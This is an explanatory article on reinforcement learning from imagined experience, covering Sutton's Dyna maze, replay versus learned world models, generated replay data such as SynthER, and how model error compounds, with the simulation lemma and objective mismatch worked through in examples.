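# Learning from imagined experience and the exploitation of learned world models

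## Real, replayed and imagined experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that steers a robot, plays a game or operates a computer) learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. The trials normally take place in the environment, the real system where the agent acts and where people ultimately judge it. They can also take place in a world model, a learned predictor of what the environment would do next. An agent with a world model can practise millions of times on experience the model generates, without wearing out equipment or disturbing customers. But the model is learned from limited observations and is wrong in places, so an agent that trains extensively inside it may learn behaviour that works in the model and fails in the environment. Researchers have asked since at least the 1980s how far imagined experience can replace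 real experience. They now ask this about robots that train in generated video and language agents that train on simulated websites, though most of the vocabulary comes from much smaller problems.

### A maze

One of those problems is a maze that Richard Sutton used in 1990 in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. The maze is a grid of 6 by 9 cells with a start, a goal and a few barriers. The *state* is the cell that the agent occupies. In every state the agent has four *actions*, up, down, left and right, and each moves it one cell unless a barrier or the edge of the grid blocks it. After each action the agent receives a *reward* of 1 if it moved into the goal and 0 otherwise. Reaching the goal ends the episode and returns the agent to the start. At first the agent doesn't know the layout, the effects of its actions or the rewards.

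A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state; here one can draw it as an arrow in every open cell. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. The shortest route through the maze takes 14 moves, so with γ = 0.95 its return is 0.95¹³, about 0.51, while the return of a 20-move detour is about 0.38. Without discounting the two would tie, since both end in a single reward of 1. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the return. It is 20 here, and would be 100 with γ = 0.99.

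The *transition model* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In this maze, every such probability is 0 or 1. An agent that knew the transition model and the rewards could compute the best policy without taking a step, but most agents have to estimate both from what they have seen. This estimate is the world model in the narrow sense. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with a broader sense, in which a world model is a general-purpose simulator. The broader sense includes systems such as Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates interactive environments, and Nvidia's Cosmos, which simulates physical scenes for robotics. Before it can predict the next state, an agent that sees camera images instead of its cell number must infer a current state from its past observations and actions.

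### The Dyna loop

Sutton's proposal, which he named Dyna, puts real and imagined practice through one learning rule. A turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The agent acts. In its current state s it takes an action a.
2. It records the reward r and the next state s′. The four items together make up one transition, and transitions recorded from the environment are *real data*.
3. It fits the model to the record. For the maze, the model can be a table with one entry for each pair of state and action.
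4. It picks some state and action, not necessarily near its present position, and reads off the model's prediction of r and s′. This is an *imagined* transition. The agent generates k of them for every real one.
5. It updates the policy from the real transition and from the imagined ones in the same way.

In the version called Dyna-Q, the update in the last step is Q-learning. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each pair, its estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting well from then on, and its policy favours the action with the highest number. Each transition moves the estimate a little:

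Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and β sets the size of the correction. The formula does not depend on where r and s′ came from, which makes the scheme simple but also allows mistakes in the model to affect the policy.

Imagined transitions let the agent learn the values along a route in fewer trips. On its first trip, the agent wanders until it happens on the goal. Only the last move is rewarded, so only that move acquires a value, which is 1 (taking β = 1 for simplicity). On the second trip, an agent without a model learns that the move before it is worth 0.95. Each later trip extends the values at most one move further back, so learning values for the whole route takes at least 14 trips. An agent with a model can carry the values backwards along stored transitions while it is still wandering near the start.

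Sutton compared k = 0, 10 and 100, averaging over 100 runs. With 100 imagined transitions per real one, the agent had generally found the shortest route and was following it by its fourth trip. Without any, the trips shortened much more slowly. (He ran this test with a variant called Dyna-AHC, which stores the policy and the values of states separately, but the values spread backwards in the same way.)

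In a deterministic maze that never changes, a table returns exactly what the agent once observed, so an imagined transition from a tried state and action repeats a recorded one. The speed-up shows that extra computation on old experience helps, but not that a learner can trust a model about moves it has never tried. Sutton himself listed the limits: there must be few enough states for tables, the agent must always know where it is, and what to imagine is chosen at random.

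His tests with changing mazes are more telling, because the model in them really is wrong. In one, a barrier closed the short route after 1,000 steps and a longer route opened elsewhere. The Dyna-AHC agent received almost no reward for the remaining 2,000 steps, while the Dyna-Q agents reliably found the other route after about 800 steps. In another test, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps and left the old route intact. Plain Dyna-Q did not find the shortcut, because its model did not contain it and further imagined experience only reinforced the longer route. Only the agent with an exploration bonus found it. The bonus was an extra reward that grew with the square root of the time since the agent had last tried an action in the real maze, and it slightly lowered the agent's rate of reward before the maze changed.

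The two mazes show that overly optimistic errors in a model are easier to correct than overly pessimistic ones. If the model overestimates the reward from going somewhere, the agent goes there and the environment can correct the error. An underestimate can last indefinitely because it keeps the agent away. Correcting overestimates still depends on step 1 of the loop, so they will persist if the agent stops acting in the environment and only imagines.

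Dyna learns from imagined experience in the background. In his 1991 paper *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, Sutton calls execution "fully reactive" because no planning comes between perceiving and acting. The results of earlier planning are already in the policy. A typical chess program instead plans when it has to move, searching ahead from the current position, picking a move and discarding most of the calculation. Both methods use a model, and many systems combine them, but the model's errors affect them differently. When a system plans at the moment of action, a bad prediction spoils the current decision. The next search starts afresh from the true state, though it may well go wrong again with the same faulty model. In background training, a bad prediction changes the stored policy, and the change stays until a later update reverses it.

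### Four things called self-generated experience

Writers use phrases like "self-generated experience" for practices that have rather little in common.

Replay departs least from real experience. The agent records its transitions and learns from them repeatedly. Each transition did happen, but a recording can be out of date, like one of the route that the barrier closed, and a set of recordings can be unrepresentative.

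Self-play produces new experience under known rules. A chess program that plays against itself may reach positions no one has ever seen, but the rules determine exactly what each move does. The program can still learn bad habits, for instance if it never faces an opponent who punishes a particular blunder, but these come from gaps in its practice rather than errors in its knowledge of how the pieces move. How the experience is classified depends on whether the programmers supplied the rules, not on the game. Zidan and colleagues recount that DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman play in several domains without being given the rules, by learning a model that predicts only what planning requires.

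A rollout in a learned model is a sequence of steps in which each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. It introduces error about the world itself, because the model predicts the consequences of the policy's actions and nobody checks those predictions against the environment. The Dreamer agents learn this way. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) also trained a policy for a video game entirely inside a network's imitation of the game. Such a model has usually learned only from transitions in the environment it imitates.

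Finally, a large generative model can take the place of the environment and generate its responses as text or video. For example, a language model can write the web page that a click would have opened, or a video model can generate what a robot's camera would have shown. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the emerging world models in robotics as learning from images and video, often at internet scale. This breadth lets a model depict situations that the robot has never recorded. But most of the training material shows other places and other machines, so the model may produce a *hallucination*, which is output that looks plausible but differs from what the real environment would do.

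Replay and self-play under exact rules can therefore leave an agent with poor coverage, but they do not teach it false environment dynamics, as learned models and generators can. The term *imagined data* applies only to the output of learned models and generators.

### Why anyone wants the substitution

A robot arm that needs 30 seconds per grasp attempt would take 347 days of nonstop work to make a million attempts, and someone would have to reset the objects and replace worn parts. If a model can generate an attempt in one second and a hundred copies run in parallel, the same million takes under three hours. This comparison slightly overstates the model's advantage, since a large video generator is itself expensive to run. Sutton's maze was also a computer program, so a real step in it took almost no time or money. Much of the research likewise uses a game or a physics simulator as the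 environment, and the number of steps taken in it is a proxy for the time and money that real hardware or real users would require.

The other reason to use imagined experience is safety. An agent learning by trial and error makes mistakes, and some are too dangerous to allow in the real world. Nobody will let a driving policy learn by ignoring a child in the road, and an agent that operates a computer can delete files or send money while it learns. In a model, such mistakes do no harm. But the same caution keeps disasters out of the real data, so a model trained only on those data has the least information about the situations where imagined practice would be most useful.

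It therefore matters whether a model can indicate how uncertain its predictions are, and why. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the environment itself. If one cell of the maze is icy and the agent slides past it one time in five, no amount of data will show whether it will slide on the next crossing. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of data. If the agent has never entered the far corner, a few visits would supply the missing data. An *ensemble* is a set of models that learn the same task separately, and their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

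### What "safely" could mean

Ha and Schmidhuber state that a model can replace the environment only if it is accurate enough for its purpose and complete enough for the problem. This condition is hard to dispute, but applying it requires specifying what that accuracy and completeness must ensure. There are at least three possibilities.

The usual claim is that a policy trained on imagined data performs as well in the environment as one trained on real data. Whether this holds depends on how much real data the second policy gets. Sutton's learning curves compare agents after equal numbers of trips through the maze. The agents that train on imagined experience do much better in this comparison, and they also take fewer real steps because their trips get shorter sooner. But they could at best match an agent with unlimited real practice.

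A different claim is that the model's own score for a policy can be trusted. Suppose a learned model of the maze contains one error, an open cell beside the goal where the real maze has a barrier, and this error shortens the shortest route to 10 moves. In the model, that route has a return of 0.95⁹, about 0.63, which is better than any real route. In the environment, the agent pushes against the barrier forever and collects nothing. Here the policy performs badly and its score is wrong, but either problem can occur without the other. In the maze with the undiscovered shortcut, plain Dyna-Q had an accurate model of the long route it was following, but its policy was still worse than it could have been. A model that makes every route look two moves shorter than it is would overrate every policy but still rank them all correctly.

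For people who have to live with the machine, the most important claim is that the policy will cause no serious harm in use. A good expected return does not establish this, because it is an average. If the maze had an open stairwell, an otherwise perfect agent might fall into it on one trip in a thousand. If the only penalty for a fall were the missed reward, the expected return would drop from 0.5133 to 0.5128, a difference too small for a test of ordinary length to detect. The policy would still perform as well as nearly any rival, and a model without the stairwell would predict its return correctly to three decimal places. A heavy penalty for falling would make the expected return reflect the danger, but it would change what the agent learns from imagined data only if the model included the stairwell.

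## What imagined data can add to recorded data

In Sutton's unchanging maze, the agent could have done as well by replaying recorded transitions as it did by using its model. Replay also takes little compute and avoids the mistakes a learned model makes, so training a model needs some further justification.

### The argument from information

A sceptic would reply that there is no reason to, and the argument is short:

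1. A training algorithm computes the model from the real data, and the model then computes the imagined data.
2. Processing a record cannot add information about whatever the record describes.
3. So imagined data hold nothing that the real data lack, and an agent that replays the real data should do just as well.

Step 2 is a theorem, the *data-processing inequality*. Write W for the unknown dynamics of the environment, D for the real data and D̂ for the imagined data. The mutual information I(W; D) measures how much knowing D reduces uncertainty about W. If the imagined data depend on the environment only through the record, then

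I(W; D̂) ≤ I(W; D)

Using a more capable model or extra random numbers doesn't change this. Similarly, if a photograph of a number plate is too blurred to show whether a character is an 8 or a B, software that sharpens the image can only guess.

It may guess well, though, if its makers built in the rule that the third character is always a digit. Step 1 leaves such knowledge out. Writing B for everything that went into the model besides the record, such as assumptions in its design or data from pretraining, the correct bound is

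I(W; D̂) ≤ I(W; D, B)

Step 3 also has a gap, since it depends on the assumption that an agent replaying D gets everything useful out of it. That assumption is exactly true in some settings.

### Where a model and replay give the same answer

Suppose an agent has taken the same action in the same state ten times, and reached cell x eight times and cell y twice. A table fitted to these data predicts x with probability 0.8. Imagined transitions and transitions drawn at random from the record therefore both lead to x 80% of the time. The average update is the same, and with enough updates the values are too.

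Parr, Li and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, proved something similar for agents that describe each state by a list of numbers, its *features*, and estimate its value as a weighted sum of them. Let the matrix Φ hold the features, one row per state. Let P hold the transition probabilities under a fixed policy, and R the rewards. The best linear model predicts the next features with a matrix P_Φ and the reward with a vector r_Φ:

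P_Φ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀPΦ  and  r_Φ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀR

Solving this model exactly gives the weights

w = (I − γP_Φ)⁻¹ r_Φ = (ΦᵀΦ − γΦᵀPΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀR

The expression on the right is also what standard methods reach directly, with no model in between.

Parr and colleagues took the transition probabilities as known. Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a finite set of recorded data in *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping* (2012). If Dyna with a least-squares linear model converges, it converges to the values that a model-free least-squares method finds on the same data. Where the agent starts its imagined steps doesn't affect those values, as long as the starting points vary in every direction of the feature space.

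Both results concern the value of a fixed policy under linear estimates. They do not easily extend to neural networks or to the search for a better policy, which attract most of the interest.

### Replay against a learned model on Atari

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, extended the argument to neural networks as a hypothesis. If a model matched the recorded data perfectly and the agent queried it only where it had data, the model would produce the same updates as replay. An imperfect model used this way should therefore do no better than replay.

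Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on 26 Atari games. The model-based agent, SimPLe, trained its policy only on imagined data, after 102,400 real interactions per game (about two hours of play). They compared it with Rainbow DQN, which learns from replay and combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. Rainbow's usual settings, meant for 50 million interactions, worked badly with so few. They therefore made it learn after every interaction instead of every fourth, and add up 20 steps of recorded reward instead of 3 before relying on its own value estimate.

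With 100,000 interactions, Rainbow trained on 3.2 million transitions drawn from replay, while SimPLe trained on 15.2 million generated by its model. Rainbow's median score, normalised by human and random play, matched SimPLe's after 70,000 interactions and was roughly 25% higher by the end. The researchers reported that Rainbow did better in 17 of the 26 games, but their table of scores shows it ahead in only 16.

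The median does not show the large differences between the agents on individual games, some of which favored SimPLe and others Rainbow. In Pong, SimPLe scored 5.2 and Rainbow −19.3, barely above random play at −20.7. In Hero, Rainbow scored 6,857 and SimPLe 1,295. The experiment shows that a tuned replay agent could match a leading model-based agent of the time in the aggregate, with less computation. Because the two agents differ in more than the source of their data, it does not measure how much a model would add to an otherwise identical agent.

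Imagined data can also do worse than replay, even when the model is exact. Van Hasselt and colleagues give an example with two states, numbered 1 and 2. From either state, the next state is 1 or 2 with equal chance. All rewards are 0, so both states are worth 0. The agent estimates the value of state s as w × s, with γ = 0.99. Suppose w is 1, when it should be 0. The discounted value of the next state is then 0.99 × 1.5 = 1.485 on average. An update from state 1, whose estimate is 1, raises w, while an update from state 2, whose estimate is 2, lowers it by about twice as much. With equal numbers of updates from each state, w shrinks towards 0. But if the agent starts more than about 68% of its imagined steps from state 1, w grows without limit. Uniform replay of whole episodes avoids this, because the starting states and the states that follow them come from the same record in matching proportions.

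The same researchers did see good uses for a learned model. An agent can use one to plan when it is about to act, since an agent that follows a falsely predicted shortcut soon discovers the error. An agent can also run a model backwards, imagining what might have led to a recorded state, so that the model's errors affect the values of imagined states but not those of real ones.

### Ten switches

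The case for replay weakens once the model has some structure. For example, a control panel with ten on/off switches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and the agent has ten actions, one per switch. Pressing a switch flips it and leaves the others unchanged, but the agent doesn't yet know what a press does.

A table needs an entry for every state and action, 10,240 in all. A *factored* model predicts each switch separately, from that switch's own position and whether the agent has just pressed it. That makes four cases per switch, or 40 in all. Let the agent start with everything off and press switches 1 to 10 in order, twice. It sees each switch go on in the first round and off in the second, and during every press it sees nine other switches stay as they were. After 20 transitions the factored model is complete and correct in all 1,024 states. (An agent that presses at random needs about 46 presses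 on average to try every switch in both positions.)

Replaying the same 20 transitions covers 20 of the 10,240 entries. Suppose someone now offers a reward for turning the odd-numbered switches on and the rest off. The record contains no example of this pattern, but the agent can practise producing it in the factored model.

None of this violates the inequality, because B includes the assumption that the switches are independent. That assumption needs to be true. Suppose instead that switch 3 jams whenever switch 7 is on. In the second round, the agent presses switch 3 while switch 7 is on, and nothing happens. The factored model fits this by predicting that switch 3, once on, stays on. It then matches every recorded transition but mispredicts the result of pressing switch 3 in 512 of the 1,024 states.

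### Why generalising values is not enough

One objection is that value estimates can generalise too. If a neural network can learn that switches are independent, perhaps the network that estimates values can learn this from replay, without a model.

In *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem that partly explains what imagined data can add. It assumes a deterministic environment with known rewards and a set of candidate models, and compares two ways to learn. The first discards every model that the recorded data contradict and keeps the optimal value functions of the remaining models. The second, which is roughly what Q-learning with replay does, uses no models and discards any candidate value function that violates Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) on a recorded transition. The first method never leaves more candidate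 value functions than the second, and for some problems it leaves fewer. When the model is an unrestricted table, the two methods leave exactly the same set.

The difference comes from states of equal value. Suppose a candidate model predicts that a move leads to cell x, but the record shows it leading to cell y, which the model places at the same distance from the goal. The record rules out the model but not its values, because they are the same for x and y and so still satisfy the relation. Anything false that those values imply about the rest of the maze also remains. Value estimates discard details of the dynamics that could have settled other questions.

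The theorem assumes that the true model is among the candidates, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. Young and colleagues therefore tried a small case, a 3-by-3 grid with the goal in one corner. The recorded data contained every transition from one-wall mazes and varying amounts of data from two-wall mazes. One agent replayed the recorded data. Two others trained on imagined rollouts that started from recorded states, one with one-step rollouts and the other with ten-step rollouts. An agent failed if, in any cell of a two-wall maze, most of its 30 training runs ended with the wrong action.

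| Recorded transitions from the two-wall mazes | Replay | One-step rollouts | Ten-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Only those along the path to the goal | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Only those from the farthest cell | fails | fails | succeeds |
| None | fails | fails | fails |

The second row shows most clearly what the model contributes. In one cell on the path, the best move is to go right, and the record shows only that move. Going up from that cell was better in all the one-wall mazes, so the replay agent wrongly generalizes that up is better. The model's task is easier because it only has to learn that walls block movement and open cells don't. It can then supply transitions for the moves that nobody tried. Every rollout started from a recorded state, so none took place in a two-wall maze, which explains the last row.

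Larger tests gave similar results. In randomly generated mazes, and in a grid where the agent had to switch on several buttons at once, a simple learned model beat replay once the problems were complex enough, although both methods used 320 transitions per update. Its advantage was larger when the agents had 100,000 real steps instead of a million. However, the simple model did unexpectedly badly with one and three buttons, and one of the more elaborate models performed poorly in nearly every test. In an open grid that labelled each cell separately, so that there was no structure to learn, the model fell further behind replay as the grid grew.

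Contrary to the usual view, errors in a learned model can sometimes help an agent learn. In a task called PanFlute, the agent earns a reward only if it takes n actions in a particular order. Random behaviour achieves this with probability 1/nⁿ, or one in 387 million for nine actions. On some of the harder versions, agents that trained in a learned model beat agents that trained in a perfect copy of the environment. The learned models had blurred the reward, predicting a little of it for sequences that were nearly right, and this guided the agent towards the correct sequence. A model from the middle of training worked better than a fully trained one. Young and colleagues expect that the same blurring would do harm in other tasks.

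### What else goes into imagined data

Imagined data can also reflect the current policy more closely than recorded data, which contains what past policies did. As a walking robot improves, its replayed transitions still come largely from the period when it kept falling over. A model can start from a recorded state and continue with the actions the robot would choose now. Dreamer trains this way, as does MBPO, an agent that branches short rollouts off real states. These rollouts add no information about the environment, but they concentrate practice on the situations the current policy leads to. The model also tends to have the least data for those situations.

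Imagined data can be useful even when all its information was already in the recorded data, because an agent may not be able to work that information out. The number 8,633 determines its two prime factors, 89 and 97, but anyone who needs them would still rather be given them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that classical information theory misjudges synthetic data because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Their main example is AlphaZero, which learned board games through self-play from short, exact rules and no human games. By the classical measures it learned almost nothing, yet it plays at a superhuman level. They propose *epiplexity*, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data.

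AlphaZero, however, had the true rules of its games. Its success shows that computation on correct knowledge is useful, but an agent with a faulty model may compute false conclusions from it. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner acquires, and that this structure may not suit a particular task.

Pretraining is the most direct exception to the sceptical argument, because it brings in data from outside the record. A language model that simulates a shopping site has been trained on text about many shops, so it may be able to produce a realistic checkout page even if the agent has never reached one. It is harder to show that this knowledge is what helps the agent. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) reports that language agents trained on synthesised experience improved much faster and more steadily over the first 40 training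 steps than agents trained on real rollouts alone, and attributes this to denser and more consistent feedback. Such feedback could help even if the generator had no information beyond the record, so fast early learning is weak evidence that knowledge from pretraining helped.

### Generated transitions as extra replay

Rollouts are unnecessary if the aim is only to improve the recorded data. In *Synthetic Experience Replay*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on complete transitions. A diffusion model is a network that turns random noise step by step into something resembling its training data. Their method, SynthER, generates each transition separately, so errors cannot build up from one to the next. The agent uses the generated transitions as additional replay data.

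They first tried it in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record and cannot act in the environment. The records came from D4RL, a standard collection in which random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. They replaced each record entirely with 5 million generated transitions. The scores of three learning algorithms, averaged over the walking and running tasks, went from 59.0 to 60.0, from 62.1 to 63.7 and from 92.9 to 92.6. The sceptic would predict this, since a faithful copy of a large record should be about as useful as the record.

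Generated data helped when the record was small. For one simulated walker, 3% of the original transitions, expanded by SynthER, were enough for nearly the original performance. Lu and colleagues also checked transitions generated from another reduced record against the simulator. These were further from the recorded transitions than copies with random noise added, yet they were more accurate. The diffusion model had evidently learned something about the dynamics that let it fill gaps in the record.

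Generated data also made larger networks worthwhile for one of the three algorithms. Its average rose from 59.0 to 65.9 with a larger network and generated data, against 59.5 with the same network and the original data. When agents could act in the environment, a million generated transitions for every 10,000 real ones let them make 20 updates per real step. Earlier work had found that this rate made the underlying algorithm worse on average. With SynthER it matched or beat a specially designed data-efficient agent in most of six environments. A plausible reading is that varied generated data keep a network from memorising a small record. (SynthER keeps refitting its generator to real transitions; refitting a generator to its own samples would risk a loss of diversity.)

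Later work has mostly tried to generate data that is better than the recorded data, not just more plentiful. *Prioritized Generative Replay* (2024) steers the generator towards transitions that score highly on a chosen measure of relevance, and takes less than 5% more training time than SynthER. *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models* (2026) uses a value estimate trained on recorded data to guide action choices inside a world model. To limit the effect of model error, the policy learns only from the generated states and actions, and the predicted rewards and next states do not enter its training objective directly. Model error can still affect training through the predicted states in longer rollouts.

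*FaST* (Campa, Das and Das, 2026) re-tests SynthER and measures a gain from steering. On nine D4RL walking and running records, agents trained only on SynthER's output averaged 73.6 with one learning algorithm and 76.2 with another, against 75.4 and 75.1 for agents trained on the real data, so the near-parity found in 2023 held up. The paper's own generator produces the state first, then the action, then the outcome. It can therefore draw ten candidate actions for each generated state and keep the one with the highest estimated *advantage*, meaning how much better the action is than the usual behaviour in that state. The estimate comes from the same record, so any gain comes from computation rather than new observations.

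On records of mediocre or mixed-quality behaviour, the selected data gave higher scores than the real data in 11 of 12 comparisons. The average gain over all 12 was 8.9 points and the largest was 28.4. Results were much less consistent on records that combined a mediocre policy with an expert one. Under one algorithm, the score for a simulated running robot fell from 93.1 on real data to 71.2 on selected data. The score for a hopping robot fell from 79.9 to 44.2, although the same generator had reached 101.5 without selection. Keeping only the highest-scoring fifth of a larger generated set failed in the same cases and about as badly. Campa and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to the advantage estimate, which both methods use. They suspect that it sometimes ranks the mediocre policy's actions above the expert's in states that both policies visited. But selection helped the walking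 robot slightly even on the record with expert data, so the mixture alone doesn't explain the failures.

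## Model error, distribution shift and compounding error

An agent that practises its current policy over many imagined steps loses the protection of SynthER's separate transitions, because each prediction in a rollout is the input for the next. People often call all the resulting failures "model error", but the term covers at least three different problems, and fixing one may not help with the others.

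### Three problems in one maze

Suppose Sutton's maze contains the icy cell again, where the agent slides one time in five. The agent has crossed it ten times and slid three times, so a table fitted to the record predicts a slide with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2. This is *one-step error on familiar data*, an error in a prediction that starts from a real state the agent has visited repeatedly. More crossings would correct this error, but other errors come from the form of the model. If a door in the maze swings back and forth and the model's input shows only where the door is now, the model can't predict which way it will swing next, however long the record is.

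*Distribution shift* arises when the policy changes. Suppose the agent has kept to an open part of the maze, where a neural network has learned that "down" always moves the agent down one cell. An update to the policy then sends the agent to another part, where a barrier blocks the way down. The network predicts that the agent will walk through it. The network's error on the recorded data is still low, but the policy now relies on predictions for cells outside that data.

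*Compounding error* can occur even if the policy never changes. Suppose the model predicts the maze as a picture, with a dot for the agent, and occasionally draws two dots. The real maze never looks like that, so the next prediction starts from a picture unlike anything in the training data and is more likely to be wrong. A few steps later, the picture may be noise. In a milder version, the model draws one dot in the wrong cell and makes no further mistakes, but the rest of the rollout still follows from the wrong position.

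Real data can reduce distribution shift if the agent is sent to the unfamiliar part of the maze to collect it. But real data can't show what should follow a picture with two dots, because the real maze never produces one. *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014) makes the same point about imperfect models in general. Their rollouts reach situations that the environment never produces, so experience offers no guidance about what to predict there.

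### One per cent per step

If every prediction has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a rollout of n steps contains no errors with probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability is 87% for the 14-move route through the maze and about 37% for 100 steps.

This figure counts only the rollouts without any error. Of the other 63%, some go wrong only on the last step, which hardly matters, some go wrong early and keep getting worse, and others make a mistake and recover. To know how much the errors matter, one has to work out the error they cause in the return.

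### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* is the standard way to translate a model's error into error in the predicted value of a policy. It goes back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which proved that an agent can learn near-optimal behaviour in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states and the effective horizon.

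We assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent knows them, so the model can be wrong only about transitions. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For the icy cell, with slide probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.1. We write δ for the largest distance between the model's and the environment's next-state distributions over all states and actions.

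Now fix a policy. Let V be its value in each state of the environment, and V̂ the value that the model implies. P and P̂ are the two sets of transition probabilities under this policy, and R holds the rewards. A state's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V = R + γPV  and  V̂ = R + γP̂V̂

Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

V − V̂ = γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂)

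The first term on the right is the effect of a single wrong prediction. Moving a share δ of the probability from one state to another changes the expected value of the next state by at most δ times the gap between the best and worst possible values, and that gap is at most 1/(1 − γ). The other term is an average of the same difference one step later, so it can't be more than γ times D, the largest difference in any state. Therefore

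D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γD,  and so  D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

The effective horizon appears twice because the model can make a wrong prediction at every step, and each wrong prediction can affect all the remaining rewards.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 99. The largest possible return is 100, so the lemma rules out almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the true limit is lower. The argument above lets another 1% of the probability go astray at every step, even when there is none left to lose. After 200 steps it has counted 200%. Lobel and Parr instead track the *overlap*, the probability that model and environment still share. At least a fraction 1 − δ of it survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains, which is the calculation that gave 37%. The shared part earns the same rewards in both, and the rest can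 differ by at most 1 per step:

D ≤ Σ γᵗ [1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ] = γδ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − δ)))

Putting tδ in place of the square bracket gives the old bound again. For δ = 0.01, the two compare like this:

| γ | Largest possible return | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

No formula that uses only γ and δ can give a tighter bound, because in some cases the error reaches this one. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 at every step in a room where, with a 1% chance per step, a trapdoor opens and drops it into a cellar without rewards or exits. A model that leaves out the trapdoor has an error of only 1% in one state, but with γ = 0.99 it predicts a return of 100 when the real return is about 50. In Lobel and Parr's example, the model has the trapdoor and the environment doesn't,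 but the bound is the same in both directions.

The bounds so far apply to a fixed policy. If an agent instead picks the policy that scores highest in the model, the model may underestimate the best policy's return by up to D and overestimate the chosen policy's return by up to D, so the chosen policy may be up to 2D worse than the best. At γ = 0.99, 2D is 99.5 out of a possible 100, which makes the guarantee almost uninformative, but at the maze's γ of 0.95 it is only 6.4 out of 20. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight bound to derive the longest effective horizon that a given error allows.

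### Why nobody can measure δ

These formulas require a value for δ, which a developer can't get from a dataset. Developers usually test a model on transitions held out from the recorded data, which gives an average error over the states that earlier policies visited. If the model's worst prediction is in a region of the state space that the agent has never entered, this test will miss it, even with a larger test set from the same data.

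Randomness causes trouble even in familiar states. An agent that stands over the trapdoor 100 times again has a 37% chance of never seeing it open. It takes 299 visits to bring that chance below 5%. The maze has roughly 200 pairs of state and action, so checking all of them this carefully would take about 60,000 steps. Sutton's agent had generally solved the maze by its fourth trip. An agent that sees through a camera may never meet exactly the same state twice.

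Total variation is also too strict for continuous quantities. If a robot arm stops at exactly 30.0 mm and the model predicts 30.1 mm with certainty, the two distributions don't overlap, so δ is 1, its maximum. Lobel and Parr mention related work that measures error differently and assumes that small differences in the state have limited effects.

A bound can also use the model's average error instead of its worst-case error. Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapts an earlier bound that averages the error over the states the policy visits in the environment, so errors in other states don't count. But measuring this average for a new policy requires running that policy in the environment, which the model was meant to make unnecessary. An average over old data can substitute only if the new policy visits much the same states.

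### Accurate models that fail and inaccurate ones that work

Developers train a model to give the recorded next states a high probability, or *likelihood*, and hope that better predictions will lead to better behaviour. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called the gap between these two aims *objective mismatch*. They looked for it in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a simplified cheetah run. They trained 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, and had a planner use each model to choose actions.

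Models that assigned a higher likelihood to data from expert behaviour tended to earn more reward. This relation weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and the researchers found no clear trend when the data represented all of it. They also followed models through training in the pole task with data from the whole state space. Reward peaked at a very different point in training from the best prediction error, which was still improving slowly after 500 passes through the data.

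Lambert and colleagues then took a model of the pole task with which the planner earned a reward of 176, close to expert level. They searched for changes to its last layer, which holds about 1% of the parameters, that would lower the reward without making the model's predictions worse, as measured by likelihood. With the resulting model, the likelihood was slightly better, but the reward over five trials was 98. The actions planned with the two models looked alike except for a peak at one time step. Because this was a deliberate attack, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, but the likelihood would not reveal it if it did.

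The maze shows the same thing more simply. Nearly all of the roughly 200 entries are correct in the model with the false opening beside the goal, yet the policy that scores best in that model earns no reward in the real maze.

Suppose the model no longer has that error, but the maze now has a board of 20 lamps, each flickering at random, in full view of the agent. If the model always predicts a dark board, it gets nearly every picture wrong, and its δ is almost 1, the maximum. But the lamps don't affect the moves or the rewards, so an agent could still use this model to find the best route.

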